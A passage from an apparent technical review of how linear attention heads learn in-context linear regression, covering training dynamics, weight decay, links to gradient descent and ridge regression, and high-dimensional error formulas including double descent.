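Zhang, Frei and Bartlett prove convergence without convexity by showing that, along the whole path, the squared length of the gradient is at least a constant c times the excess error (the error above the minimum). Gradient flow lowers the error at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so the excess error falls at least as fast as e^(−ct). For small σ, c is proportional to σ², so the guaranteed convergence becomes very slow as the starting weights approach the saddle at zero.

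Some evidence suggests that the special starting point is a convenience for the proof. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) reports that softmax attention trained from random weights on this kind of task also develops diagonal key–query matrices and value weights concentrated in the last entry. These are largely the patterns that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett impose from the start.

The theorem doesn't cover finite datasets. When prompts outnumber the unknowns, the unpenalised regression normally has a single solution, and by the saddle argument it is the only point with a nonzero v₂₂ at which training can stop. With fewer prompts, many perfect fits exist, and the one a head reaches depends on the path of training. Like Γ, M moves only in combinations of the prompts' features, so a head that starts close to zero and reaches a perfect fit ends near the smallest one. Here, however,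 size is measured by the entries of M, which differ from those of Γ by a factor of d in all columns except the last. If the squared-label weights m₂₁ are kept, as Lu and colleagues do, the result can differ from their ridgeless solution.

Lu and colleagues tested the reduction with a linear attention layer that has full V, K and Q matrices. They trained it with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, on fixed datasets with input dimensions of 20, 40 and 80. Training continued until the error converged, typically after 10,000 passes through the data. At the larger dimensions, the errors on new tasks followed the general trend of the theory. They deviated from it when the number of prompts was close to the number of unknowns, which the researchers suggest may be due to numerical instability. Bai and Huang found the extremely small eigenvalue in this same region, so incomplete convergence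 is another plausible cause. The comparison covers only errors, and two different matrices can have similar errors.

### Plateaus and sudden drops

Zhang, Singh and colleagues followed all of training from small initial weights, again with noiseless labels and an error averaged over unlimited prompts. They compared training a layer's key–query product M as one matrix, as most theoretical papers do, with training K and Q separately, as is done in working transformers.

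With a merged M, the error stays almost flat for a long time and then falls in one abrupt drop. Near zero, v₂₂ grows at a rate proportional to M, and M at a rate proportional to v₂₂. Both therefore grow exponentially, which looks like standing still until they reach a noticeable size. For independent inputs with unit variance, the researchers derive the whole curve. The prediction at time t is c(t) times b·q, where

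c(t)  =  e^(2√d·t) / [ (1 + (d + 1)/ℓ)(e^(2√d·t) − 1) + √d/a² ]

and a is the initial norm of the value weights, equal to that of the key–query weights. This is an S-shaped curve. With d = 4 and ℓ = 31 it climbs from almost zero to 31/36, or about 0.86. Going from a tenth to nine tenths of that height takes about 1.1 units of time however small the initial weights are. Making them ten times smaller only delays the climb, by about 1.15 units.

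Training K and Q separately makes the error drop in stages. In the simplest version, each head has keys and queries of length one, and there are at least d heads. The layer then has 2^d possible fixed points, and at each one it uses only a different subset of the inputs' principal directions. Training from small weights visits d + 1 of these points, adding directions in order of input variance, largest first. In an experiment with four-dimensional inputs, the variances along the principal directions were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and each prompt had 31 examples. The theory predicts plateaus at errors of 1, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21 and a final error of 0.14, and the simulated curves matched these levels well.

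At each plateau the layer approximates principal component regression, which fits labels using only the directions in which the inputs vary most. If training stopped at the third plateau of this experiment, the layer would use only two of the four directions, no matter how much information the prompt contained about the other two.

The waits are also much longer than with a merged matrix. The prediction is a product of three small factors instead of two, so near zero each factor grows in proportion to its own square. The time a direction takes to emerge is roughly one over the product of the initial weight and the square of its input variance. Halving the initial weights doubles the wait, whereas with a merged matrix halving them only adds a constant. From equal initial weights, a direction with variance 0.1 takes 16 times as long as one with variance 0.4.

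Longer keys and queries remove many of the plateaus. With eight-dimensional inputs, the error curve had eight plateaus at key length one, four clear ones at length two and two at length four. All the key–query pairs in a head share one value weight, and once that weight has grown, the remaining pairs learn quickly. A head with the full-length keys that Lu and colleagues assume should have only the initial plateau. Larger initial weights also shorten the plateaus. With the largest that Zhang, Singh and colleagues tried, the error fell smoothly from the start. They think practical initialisations lie between these extremes.

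With unlimited data, both kinds of layer reach the same global minimum and differ only in how long they take and in what they compute if training stops early. With limited data, they can also reach different solutions. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) compares the two on fixed datasets. Both arrived at similar, nearly diagonal matrices when there were more than about d² prompts, but with fewer prompts, training K and Q separately gave a lower error on new ones. The exact theory uses the merged matrix, so it may understate how well a real linear attention layer does when prompts are scarce.

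### Weight decay is a different penalty

Practitioners usually regularise a network with weight decay, which shrinks every trained weight slightly at each step. In plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Weight decay is exactly the ridge penalty if the trained weights are the entries of Γ, or if the value matrix is fixed as in Bai and Huang's model, but not if v₂₂ and M are both trained.

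Suppose the loss includes a penalty of c(v₂₂² + ‖M‖²), with Γ = v₂₂M. Many pairs of v₂₂ and M give the same Γ, and training can lower the penalty without changing any prediction by moving to the cheapest pair. Substituting M = Γ/v₂₂ gives

```
v₂₂² + ‖M‖²  =  v₂₂² + ‖Γ‖²/v₂₂²
             ≥  2‖Γ‖,   with equality when v₂₂² = ‖Γ‖
```

The second line uses the fact that the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. Weight decay on v₂₂ and M therefore penalises the norm of Γ, while ridge regression penalises the squared norm.

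In the one-number regression from the first section, the ridge estimate 13/(5 + λ) gets smaller as λ grows but never reaches zero. With a penalty of 2c|w| instead, the solution is (13 − c)/5 for c below 13 and exactly zero for c of 13 or more. In the same way, strong enough weight decay can turn an attention head off completely.

Short of that point, the consequences are mild. The gradient of 2c‖Γ‖ is 2cΓ/‖Γ‖, which is also the gradient of an ordinary ridge penalty with strength c/‖Γ‖. Every nonzero solution under weight decay is therefore also a ridge solution, for a λ that depends on the data. The theory of the ridge solution still applies, but the λ in its formulas isn't the number that a practitioner would set. (This again leaves out the factor d. Including it makes decay on M weigh more heavily on the first d columns of Γ than on the squared-label column.)

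Separate decay on K and Q changes more. Among all K and Q with the product M, the smallest possible value of ‖K‖² + ‖Q‖² is twice the sum of M's singular values. The singular values are the factors by which M stretches vectors along its principal directions, and the number of nonzero ones is the rank of M. If v₂₂ also decays, the smallest possible value of v₂₂² + ‖K‖² + ‖Q‖² is 3s^(2/3), where s is the sum of the singular values of Γ. The table compares the three penalties for two diagonal matrices with the same Frobenius norm.

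| Weights that decay | Penalty on Γ | Γ with diagonal (5, 0) | Γ with diagonal (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ itself | ‖Γ‖² | 25 | 25 |
| v₂₂ and M | 2‖Γ‖ | 10 | 10 |
| v₂₂, K and Q | 3 · (sum of singular values)^(2/3) | 8.8 | 11.0 |

Only the last penalty distinguishes between them, and it favors the matrix of rank one. This preference is unhelpful for regression with isotropic inputs and tasks, where the best matrix is close to a multiple of the identity. Multiples of the identity have the largest sum of singular values of any d × d matrices with the same Frobenius norm, √d times that norm. For d = 100, this is ten times the sum for a matrix of rank one with the same norm.

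The effect also occurs in larger networks. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, found that the weight decay commonly used in vision and language models significantly lowers the rank of the key–query and value–output products, even when every training example is new. As in earlier work, they found that the loss of rank can make language models worse, and they saw some benefit from setting the decay of the attention weights separately.

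## What the learned matrix contains and what it computes on a prompt

Suppose pretraining has unlimited prompts, a new task vector in each, and no penalty. The best Γ then depends only on a few averages, and we can calculate it by hand. Its squared-label weights are zero because every task vector is as likely as its negative. If we also leave out the factor d, the prompt matrix is H = qbᵀ, where q is the query input and b is the average product of label and input.

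At the minimum, the prediction error times H averages to zero. As a matrix equation, this condition is

E[qqᵀ] Γ E[bbᵀ]  =  E[qqᵀ] E[wbᵀ]

The factor E[qqᵀ] cancels, which leaves

Γ  =  E[wbᵀ] (E[bbᵀ])⁻¹

This is the least squares formula for predicting the task vector w from b. Pretraining compares predictions only with query labels, but it produces the same matrix as a regression fitted directly to the hidden task vectors.

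### The best matrix for Gaussian inputs

Let the inputs have covariance Λ, the task vectors have independent standard Gaussian entries and the noise have variance ρ. Write Ĉ for the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the ℓ labelled examples, which is the prompt's own covariance. Then b is Ĉw plus an average of noise times input, and the two averages are

E[wbᵀ]  =  Λ
E[bbᵀ]  =  Λ · [ (1 + 1/ℓ)Λ + ((tr Λ + ρ)/ℓ) I ]

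If Ĉ equalled Λ in every prompt and the labels had no noise, E[bbᵀ] would be Λ². The noise adds the 1/ℓ term containing ρ, and random differences between Ĉ and Λ add the other 1/ℓ terms. For Gaussian inputs, those other terms follow from the average of (xxᵀ)², which is 2Λ² + (tr Λ)Λ.

The bracketed term is the matrix S from the previous section with label noise included, and the best Γ is S⁻¹. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett derived this Γ as the limit of gradient flow for noiseless labels, and Wu and colleagues extended the result to noisy labels.

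With very long prompts S approaches Λ, so the head multiplies b by Λ⁻¹ and undoes the distortion that the input distribution causes. With shorter prompts S is larger, and the head shrinks its estimate. If Λ is the identity and there is no noise, the head multiplies b by

1 / (1 + (d + 1)/ℓ)

For d = 20 this factor is about 0.49 with 20 examples per prompt and 0.90 with 200.

The learned matrix shrinks b because b is a poor estimate of w in a short prompt. With 20 examples, the average squared length is 20 for w, 41 for b, and 21 for the difference b − w. Scaling b by 0.49 minimizes the mean squared error, but the error is still 51% of the label variance. With 200 examples, it is about 10%. The labels in this example have no noise, so least squares on the same 20 examples would recover w exactly.

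When the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the shrinkage is stronger along the directions with less variance. In the four-dimensional experiment from the previous section, the input variances were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and each prompt had 31 examples. On average, the best head recovers 90% of the task vector's component along the first direction and only 74% along the last. The resulting error is 0.14, the value at which that experiment's training curves ended.

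### One step of gradient descent

There is another way to read the same rule. Suppose we wanted to fit a vector u to the examples of one prompt by gradient descent on

L(u)  =  (1/2ℓ) · sum of (u·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

The gradient is the average of (u·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. At u = 0 this is −b, so a step of size η from zero gives u = ηb and the prediction ηb·q. A head with Γ = ηI makes the same prediction.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, gave weights that do this. Up to scaling, they are

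```
K  =  Q  =   I   0          V  =   0   0
             0   0                 0   η
```

The keys and queries copy the inputs, and each value is the label times η. The hand-weighted head in the first section had these weights with η = 1, so it was taking a gradient step when it predicted 3 instead of 4. Von Oswald and colleagues also found in experiments that a trained linear attention layer behaves like a single such step.

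Two theoretical papers then explained the match. Mahankali and colleagues proved that one step of gradient descent is optimal for a single head when the inputs are isotropic, and derived the step size. In the notation used here, it is η = 1/(1 + (d + 1 + ρ)/ℓ), the isotropic case of S⁻¹. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, allowed any input covariance but assumed noiseless labels. They left all the layer's weights free and found that a global minimum still has the form above, except that S⁻¹ replaces the single number η.

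Preconditioning means multiplying a gradient by a matrix before taking the step, which allows different step sizes in different directions. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett point out that even an infinitely long prompt gives b = Λw, so when the inputs have unequal variances, a plain step fails because it overweights the directions in which they vary most. This problem doesn't appear in experiments with isotropic inputs, because there the best preconditioner is a multiple of the identity.

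Ahn and colleagues describe the term tr Λ/ℓ in S as a regulariser that strengthens when prompts are short or the inputs have high variance. The regulariser's form also depends on the task distribution. Mahankali and colleagues consider task vectors with covariance Λ⁻¹, which vary most in the directions where the inputs vary least. For these tasks, the formula E[wbᵀ](E[bbᵀ])⁻¹ gives Λ⁻¹ divided by 1 + (d + 1 + ρ)/ℓ, so every direction shrinks by the same factor.

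The gradient descent reading is correct, but it is less informative for a single head than it may seem, because any matrix Γ is the preconditioner of some gradient step from zero. Wu and colleagues use this equivalence to define their model, writing the head as one step with a matrix step size. Even a head with random weights takes such a step, though usually a useless one. The step from zero therefore comes from the architecture, and pretraining only chooses its preconditioner. The head does not repeat the step or check for convergence. The reading is more informative for stacked layers, since each layer can take a further step.

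In the four-example prompt, with w = (2, −1) and η = 1, the first gradient step from zero reaches (1.5, −0.75), which is 75% of the way to w. A second step would reach (1.875, −0.9375), but it needs the gradient at (1.5, −0.75), and a single head computes only the gradient at zero.

### A learned starting point

Starting from zero is sensible if the task vectors average to zero. If they cluster around some other vector β, a better method would start from β and use the prompt only to estimate the difference. *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* shows that a layer of linear attention can do this when a linear feed-forward layer follows it. The output of the block is then

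ŷ  =  [ β + Γ · (average of (yᵢ − β·xᵢ)xᵢ) ] · q

which is one preconditioned gradient step from β.

Both parts of this formula use pieces of the layer that the single-head theory leaves out. The attention layer adds its input Z to its output, so the query input reaches the feed-forward layer unchanged, and that layer's weights map it to β·q. The correction −β·xᵢ comes from the label-free term, with v₂₁ = −v₂₂β.

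In the four-example prompt, suppose β = (2, 0) and the preconditioner is the identity. Subtracting β·xᵢ from the labels leaves 0, −1, −1 and 1, and the average product of these residuals with the inputs is (0, −0.75). A step from β therefore ends at (2, −0.75), while a step from zero ends at (1.5, −0.75). For the query input (3, 1), the prediction is 5.25 starting from β and 3.75 starting from zero. The right answer is 5.

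Subtracting β·xᵢ from the labels turns the problem back into one with zero-mean tasks. The block has the same strengths and weaknesses on this problem as the head without a feed-forward layer.

### Ridge regression on the prompt itself

The in-prompt ridge estimator, the best possible predictor for Gaussian tasks, also starts from b. Written side by side, the two estimates of w look alike:

```
trained head:       ( Λ + (1/ℓ)Λ + ((tr Λ + ρ)/ℓ) I )⁻¹ b
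in-prompt ridge:    ( Ĉ + (ρ/ℓ) I )⁻¹ b
```

Wu and colleagues describe the head's rule as a regularised Newton step. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, which for L(u) is the prompt's covariance, Ĉ. Ridge regression takes a regularised Newton step with Ĉ itself, while the head replaces Ĉ with the average covariance over all prompts, which it inverts once, during pretraining.

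Earlier, a matrix with 2 in both diagonal entries and −1 in the other two recovered the task vector from the three-example prompt. That matrix is Ĉ⁻¹ for that prompt. Without noise, ridge regression computes Ĉ⁻¹ separately for each prompt.

Pretraining pushes the head towards ridge regression. Mahankali and colleagues show that, with isotropic inputs, the pretraining error equals a constant plus the mean squared distance between the head's estimate of w and the ridge estimate. This holds because the ridge estimate is the mean of w given the prompt. The constant is ridge regression's own error, which no choice of weights can reduce. But the head cannot match the ridge estimate exactly, because its estimate is at most quadratic in the example inputs, while the ridge estimate requires inverting a matrix built from them.

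### How far the head falls short

The isotropic set-up of Lu and colleagues makes the gap easy to calculate. Their inputs have variance 1/d in each entry, so tr Λ = 1. Let α = ℓ/d be the number of examples per input dimension, and call the following ratio ν₀:

ν₀  =  (1 + ρ)/α

As d grows with α fixed, the first d columns of the best Γ, now with the factor d restored, approach the identity matrix divided by 1 + ν₀. The error on new tasks approaches

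1 + ρ − 1/(1 + ν₀)

Of this, ρ is the noise in the query's own label, which nobody can predict. The excess above ρ is a fairer measure of how well a method estimates w. Lu and colleagues also derive the error of the ridge estimator. With some rearrangement, the excess errors E of the two methods satisfy very similar equations:

```
trained head:       1/E  =  1 + α/(ρ + 1)
in-prompt ridge:    1/E  =  1 + α/(ρ + E)
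```

The denominator on the right measures the effective noise in each example when it is used to estimate w. For ridge regression, this is the label noise plus the method's remaining error, which shrinks as examples accumulate. For the head, it is the label noise plus 1, the variance of the noiseless label. The head does not use the prompt's own covariance, so it cannot separate the contributions of different components of w to a label. When it estimates one component, the others therefore act as noise.

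| ρ | α | Error of the head | Error of in-prompt ridge | Ratio of excess errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.512 | 0.105 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.102 | 0.0111 | 83 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.667 | 1.618 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.167 | 1.099 | 1.7 |

With little noise, the head predicts much less accurately than ridge regression. At ρ = 0.01, it needs ten examples per dimension to do slightly better than ridge regression does with one. When the noise is as strong as the signal (ρ = 1), the two perform similarly. The equations imply that the head's excess error is always less than 1 + 1/ρ times that of ridge regression, and that the ratio approaches this bound as prompts get longer. The bound is 2 for ρ = 1 and 101 for ρ = 0.01.

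The gap also means that a single linear head cannot account for the accuracy of the transformer that Garg and colleagues trained on noiseless prompts. That transformer came close to least squares, which makes no error once there are as many examples as dimensions. With their 20 dimensions and 40 examples, the best linear head would have an error equal to 34% of the label variance.

To measure how much pretraining contributes, Lu and colleagues suggest comparing the trained head with one that skips pretraining and uses the identity matrix for Γ. On isotropic inputs, the untrained head's error is ν₀ + ρ. For ρ = 0.01 and α = 10, that is 0.111, slightly higher than the trained head's 0.102. At α = 1 it is 1.02, compared with 0.512 for the trained head and 1.01 for always predicting 0. In the isotropic case, pretraining on unlimited data therefore learns only one useful number, 1/(1 + ν₀), which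 matters mainly when prompts are short. With unequal input variances, the untrained head would predict poorly at any prompt length.

### When the head is nearly optimal

Wu and colleagues correctly conclude that the pretrained head closely matches optimally tuned ridge regression. This is consistent with the 83-fold difference in excess error because their theorem assumes that the signal is at most a constant times as strong as the noise, and it compares errors only up to constant factors.

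Let λᵢ be the variance of the inputs along their i-th principal direction. Up to constants, the excess error of either method is

sum over i of min(μ, λᵢ)

with μ = ρ/ℓ for ridge regression and μ = (tr Λ + ρ)/ℓ for the head. Each direction contributes its full variance if that is below μ, meaning that the prompt is too short to reveal anything useful about it, and otherwise contributes μ. If tr Λ is at most c times ρ, the head's μ is at most 1 + c times the other one, and the sums differ by no more than that factor. In the set-up of Lu and colleagues, ρ = 1 means c = 1. At ρ = 0.01, the noise level in many of their simulations, c is 100, and a guarantee up to a factor of 101 says little.

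Wu and colleagues call the head a "statistical shortcut" to the best estimator. That description is fair when the labels are noisy, because the head replaces a matrix inversion for each prompt with a fixed multiplication and loses only a modest amount of accuracy. When the labels are nearly noiseless, the loss of accuracy is large.

The theorem also requires prompts in use to be about as long as those in pretraining. Ridge regression adjusts its penalty to the number of examples, while S⁻¹ stays tuned to the pretraining length. A head pretrained on 20-dimensional prompts with 20 noiseless examples uses the same factor of 0.49 at any prompt length. Even on an infinitely long prompt, where b equals w, it would predict only about half the correct value.

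The head also does worse than ridge regression when prompts are shorter than those used in pretraining. Wu and colleagues compare the two on a prompt with M examples, where the pretraining prompts had a larger number, N, and the noise is about as strong as the signal. If the variance along the i-th direction falls off as i⁻ᵃ for some a above 1, the excess error of ridge regression scales as M^(1/a)/M and that of the head as N^(1/a)/M. For a = 2 and pretraining prompts four times as long, the head's excess error is about twice as large, up to constants. If the variances fall exponentially, the rates are (log M)/M and (log N)/M, a much smaller difference.

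### The matrix after finite pretraining

Real pretraining uses a limited number of task vectors, k, and of prompts, n. These limits are easiest to add one at a time.

Suppose first that there are unlimited prompts but they all draw on the same k task vectors. Let R be the average of wwᵀ over those k vectors. It takes the place of the true task covariance, which is the identity. In the scaling of Lu and colleagues, the regression of w on d·b then gives

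Γ  =  R (R + ν₀I)⁻¹

apart from small corrections. Along a principal direction of R in which the pretraining tasks have variance r, the head multiplies its measurement of w by r/(r + ν₀). This is the standard formula for estimating a quantity of variance r from a measurement with noise of variance ν₀. The head shrinks its estimate most where the pretraining tasks varied least.

With very many tasks, R is close to the identity and every factor is 1/(1 + ν₀), as before. With k = 2d tasks, the variances r range from about 0.09 to 2.9 by chance. At ρ = 0.01 and α = 10, the factors then range from about 0.46 to 0.97, whereas the right value for new tasks is 0.91 in every direction. With fewer than d tasks, some directions have r = 0, and the head discards the prompt's information about them.

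A limited number of prompts and a ridge penalty λ both add to the shrinkage. Lu and colleagues find that, for large d, the learned matrix behaves on average like

Γ  =  R (R + νI)⁻¹    with    ν  =  (1 + ρ)/α + ξ

The number ξ is the effective ridge, the penalty that would have the same average effect if prompts were unlimited. Their equation for it can be rearranged as

ξ  =  λ / (1 − D/n)

where D is the effective number of unknowns that pretraining fits. It equals d² times the average of (r + ν₀)/(r + ν₀ + ξ) over the variances r of R. Because D itself depends on ξ, the two have to be solved for together.

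When prompts far outnumber the roughly d² unknowns, D/n is close to zero and ξ is λ. With fewer prompts, the same penalty has a stronger effect. The table shows the solution for λ = 0.01, ρ = 0.01, α = 1 and unlimited distinct tasks, where R is the identity.

| n/d² | Effective ridge ξ | Factor 1/(1 + ν) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.03 | 0.248 |
| 1 | 0.147 | 0.464 |
| 2 | 0.0198 | 0.493 |
| unlimited | 0.01 | 0.495 |

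In the ridgeless limit, where λ goes to zero, ξ also goes to zero if n is larger than d². If n is smaller, ξ approaches the positive value at which D equals n, because the head cannot fit more unknowns than it has prompts. In that case, with unlimited tasks, the average factor is n/d² times the best factor, 1/(1 + ν₀). For example, a head pretrained on half as many prompts as unknowns is on average half as large as it should be.

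The small corrections to R(R + νI)⁻¹ come from the average of the k pretraining task vectors, which is never exactly zero. They change Γ along a single direction and put a multiple of (R + νI)⁻¹ times the average task into the squared-label column. The head thus stores its average pretraining task, as the layer's algebra allows. Their effect on the average error disappears as d grows.

Lu and colleagues derived the formula partly with heuristic arguments from random matrix theory, and the errors they calculated from it agree closely with simulations at d = 100. The formula gives only the average behaviour of Γ. The matrix learned from any particular pretraining set also contains random deviations, which cancel in quantities linear in Γ but add to the squared error. These deviations become very large when n is close to d² and the penalty is tiny, so predictions can be poor even when the factor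 is near its ideal value.

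## How much pretraining data and how long a prompt are needed

Whether a prompt is long enough depends on the number of labelled examples per dimension, α = ℓ/d, because the noise in the head's estimate of the task vector is ν₀ = (1 + ρ)/α. With 200 examples and noiseless labels, the best linear head's error is about 10% of the label variance in 20 dimensions, but about 91% in 2,000 dimensions.

A useful measure of the amount of pretraining data is τ = n/d², where n is the number of prompts. Γ has d² + d unknown entries and each prompt supplies one equation for them, so τ is roughly the number of prompts per unknown. If d doubles, keeping α and τ the same takes four times as many prompts, each twice as long, or eight times as many labelled examples in total.

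Lu and colleagues therefore let d, ℓ and n grow together while α, τ and κ = k/d stay fixed, where k is the number of distinct tasks. They list identifying these scales among their main results. If n grew only in proportion to d, a high-dimensional head would learn almost nothing, and if n grew like d³, data would no longer be scarce. When n grows in proportion to d², the error approaches a limit that depends on the amount of data.

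Suppose that every prompt has its own task vector and that λ goes to zero. For τ above 1, their formula then simplifies to

error  =  τ/(τ − 1) · (1 + ρ − 1/(1 + ν₀))

The expression in brackets is the error with unlimited pretraining data. Getting within 10% of that error requires τ = 11, and reducing the excess part of the expression to 0.1 requires α = 9(1 + ρ). For d = 100 and ρ = 0.01, this means 110,000 prompts of 909 examples each, or about 100 million labelled examples to fit 10,100 numbers.

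### Calculating the error without running the training

Lu and colleagues begin by averaging the squared error over new prompts for a fixed Γ. For large d, the result is

error  =  (1 + ν₀) · tr(ΓΓᵀ)/d  −  2 · tr(Γ)/d  +  1 + ρ

Here Γ denotes only the first d columns, because the contribution of the squared-label column vanishes as d grows. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so tr(ΓΓᵀ) is the sum of the squared entries of Γ. The error therefore depends on only two numbers.

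Of the two, tr(ΓΓᵀ) is much harder to calculate because the random deviations in Γ do not cancel in it. At d = 100, deviations of typical size 0.1 in each of Γ's 10,000 entries raise the error by 1 + ν₀, which is more than the variance of a noiseless label.

Both traces depend on the inverse matrix in the ridge solution,

(sum of h_μh_μᵀ + (n/d)λI)⁻¹

which mathematicians call a resolvent. It is random because the prompts are random, and with only about d² prompts it does not settle down to a fixed matrix. If the features were independent with variance 1, the eigenvalues of the average of h_μh_μᵀ would all be close to 1 for a very large n. At τ = 1 they would instead spread out between 0 and 4. But traces involving the resolvent do settle down, because they average over many eigenvalues. The aim is to find a deterministic equivalent, a fixed matrix that gives the same traces as the resolvent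 when d is large.

One can be found by removing a single prompt from the pretraining set. The resolvent G of the remaining prompts is independent of the removed prompt's features h, so hᵀGh should be close to its average. This average, suitably scaled, is denoted χ and is nearly the same for every prompt. Putting the prompt back into the fit divides the head's error on that prompt by 1 + χ. Applying this step to all n prompts leads to a fixed matrix in which χ is the only unknown. Since χ is itself a trace involving this matrix, it must satisfy a self-consistent equation, meaning one with χ on both sides. Substituting ξ = λ(1 + χ) gives the equation for the effective ridge ξ in the previous section.

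Lu and colleagues get tr(ΓΓᵀ) from the same calculation by appending each query's label to its feature vector and adding a small multiple π of a fixed matrix before inverting. The derivative of one entry of the result with respect to π gives the trace. A single deterministic equivalent therefore gives both numbers in the error for any τ, α, κ, ρ and λ.

### Proven and unproven steps

Lu and colleagues prove the error formula for a fixed Γ and the identities that extract the two traces from the resolvent, but they do not prove that their fixed matrix is equivalent to the resolvent. Their argument for this equivalence uses five approximations. They replace hᵀGh with its average given the task, the products of features with their averages, and the resolvent without one prompt with the full one. They also drop terms of order 1/ℓ and treat χ as equal for all tasks. Each approximation leaves an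 error, and they state exactly which bounds on these errors a proof would need. They also assume that the equivalence holds for derivatives with respect to π.

The derivation also makes a smaller simplification by giving the task vectors length exactly √d, although they are Gaussian in the model. This made no visible difference in simulations with d above about 80.

To test the formulas, Lu and colleagues solved the ridge regression on randomly generated prompts at d = 100 and measured the error of the resulting Γ. The average errors followed the theoretical curves, with 10 runs for each curve in τ and 20 to 100 runs for each curve in α. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues extended the method to task vectors with any covariance and found similar agreement at d = 120. The formulas are therefore unlikely to contain a serious mistake, at least in the range the simulations cover.

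No complete proof of the formulas seems to have appeared. Four of the five original researchers were still using the same partly heuristic method in October 2026, when Letey, Lu and colleagues extended the formulas to nonlinear labels. The main difficulty is that a prompt's features depend on one another, while many classical theorems about resolvents assume independent entries. In *Anisotropic local law for non-separable sample covariance matrices*, Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026) prove close control of resolvents for some kinds of dependent features. Their theorem requires quantities like hᵀAh to stay close to their averages and limits the higher-order dependence between features. Someone would still have to show that prompt features meet these conditions, which could be harder because many prompts share a task vector.

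The formulas also assume Gaussian inputs. Maleki and colleagues list extending high-dimensional limits of this kind to non-Gaussian data as a direction for future work.

### Double descent

The effect of pretraining data is easiest to see with very long prompts, a new task for every prompt and no penalty. When α and κ go to infinity, the new-task error becomes

```
1 − τ + ρ/(1 − τ)      for τ below 1
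ρτ/(τ − 1)             for τ above 1
```

This is the error of ordinary ridgeless regression with d² independent Gaussian features. The table shows it for ρ = 0.01, along with the general formula's errors for two positive penalties.

| τ | Prompts at d = 100 | No penalty | λ = 0.0001 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 9,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 9,900 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
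| 1 | 10,000 | unbounded | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 1.1 | 11,000 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Without a penalty, the error follows a double descent pattern. Going from 9,000 prompts to 9,900 makes it five times as large, and the head then does no better than one that always predicts 0. The error returns to its earlier low of 0.20 only at about 10,500 prompts.

The peak occurs where the number of prompts equals the number of unknowns. With fewer prompts, some Γ fits every query label exactly, including its noise. With more prompts, an exact fit is generally impossible, so the noise partly averages out. When the two numbers are equal, only one Γ fits all the labels, and its entries may have to be very large.

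The same thing happens with a single unknown weight. Suppose the true weight is 1 and the only data point has feature 0.1 and noise 0.1. The label is 0.2, so the fitted weight is 2, which is off by 1. If we add a data point with feature 1 and noise 0.1, the fitted weight is off by only 0.11. If we instead give the original data point a second feature equal to 1, with its own unknown weight, the smallest exact fit spreads the noise over both weights, and the noise changes the weight vector by a length of only 0.1. Adding either data or unknowns helps because the fit no longer has to match the noise using one small feature alone.

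In the formula for τ below 1, the term 1 − τ is the part of the signal that the head has not yet learned. It shrinks steadily as data are added. The other term, ρ/(1 − τ), contains the query's noise and the error caused by fitting noise in pretraining. Their sum is smallest at τ = 1 − √ρ, which is 0.9 in the table. If the noise is at least as strong as the signal (ρ ≥ 1), the error rises from the first prompts until τ reaches 1.

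Letey, Lu and colleagues work out an even more extreme case, in which the labels depend on w·x through a function with no linear part, such as the square. A linear head can learn nothing useful from such labels, and the best it could do would be to always answer 0. The error is ρ′/(1 − τ) below τ = 1 and ρ′τ/(τ − 1) above it, where ρ′ is the mean squared label. The error still peaks at τ = 1, although the head can only fit noise, and neither longer prompts nor more tasks change this peak.

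A ridge penalty lowers the peak by making large entries costly. With unlimited tasks, the general formula of Lu and colleagues can be rearranged as

```
error  =  (error of the average Γ) / (1 − f²/τ)

f  =  (1 + ν₀) / (1 + ν₀ + ξ)
```

The numerator is the error the head would have if its matrix had no random deviations, and the denominator accounts for those deviations. The number f is the fraction of the unknowns that pretraining effectively fits. Without a penalty, f equals τ below τ = 1 and stays at 1 above it, so the denominator reaches zero at τ = 1. With λ = 0.01, f is about 0.90 at τ = 1 and the denominator is 0.18. The shrinkage also raises the numerator from 0.010 to 0.019, but this increase is small compared with the infinite peak that the penalty removes.

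At smaller α and κ the curves look more complicated, but the ridgeless error still grows like 1/|1 − τ| near τ = 1, on both pretraining tasks and new ones. Lu and colleagues do not expect such a peak when a model trains on fresh data. A model that sees each prompt only once cannot fit all the label noise exactly.

### When longer prompts increase the error

Without a penalty, longer prompts can make predictions worse, even though the additional examples give more information about the task. The next table shows errors on new tasks, calculated from the formulas of Lu and colleagues, for d = 100 and ρ = 0.01. Pretraining uses 20,000 prompts but only 50 distinct task vectors (τ = 2, κ = 0.5), and prompts have the same length in pretraining and in use.

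| Examples per prompt | α | No penalty | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.23 | 1.21 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.27 | 0.60 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 5.7 | 0.53 |

Fifty task vectors span only 50 of the 100 dimensions. The pretraining tasks have no component in the other 50, so the average product of label and input, b, contains only sampling noise there. As prompts get longer, this noise shrinks, and so do the features built from it. Unpenalised regression still uses these features to fit the noise in the query labels, which takes larger weights as the features shrink. The large weights do little harm on the pretraining tasks because they multiply tiny features. But a new task vector has components of ordinary size in those 50 dimensions, and the head multiplies them by the same large weights. At α = 1,000, the error is about 0.02 on pretraining tasks and 5.7 on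 new ones.

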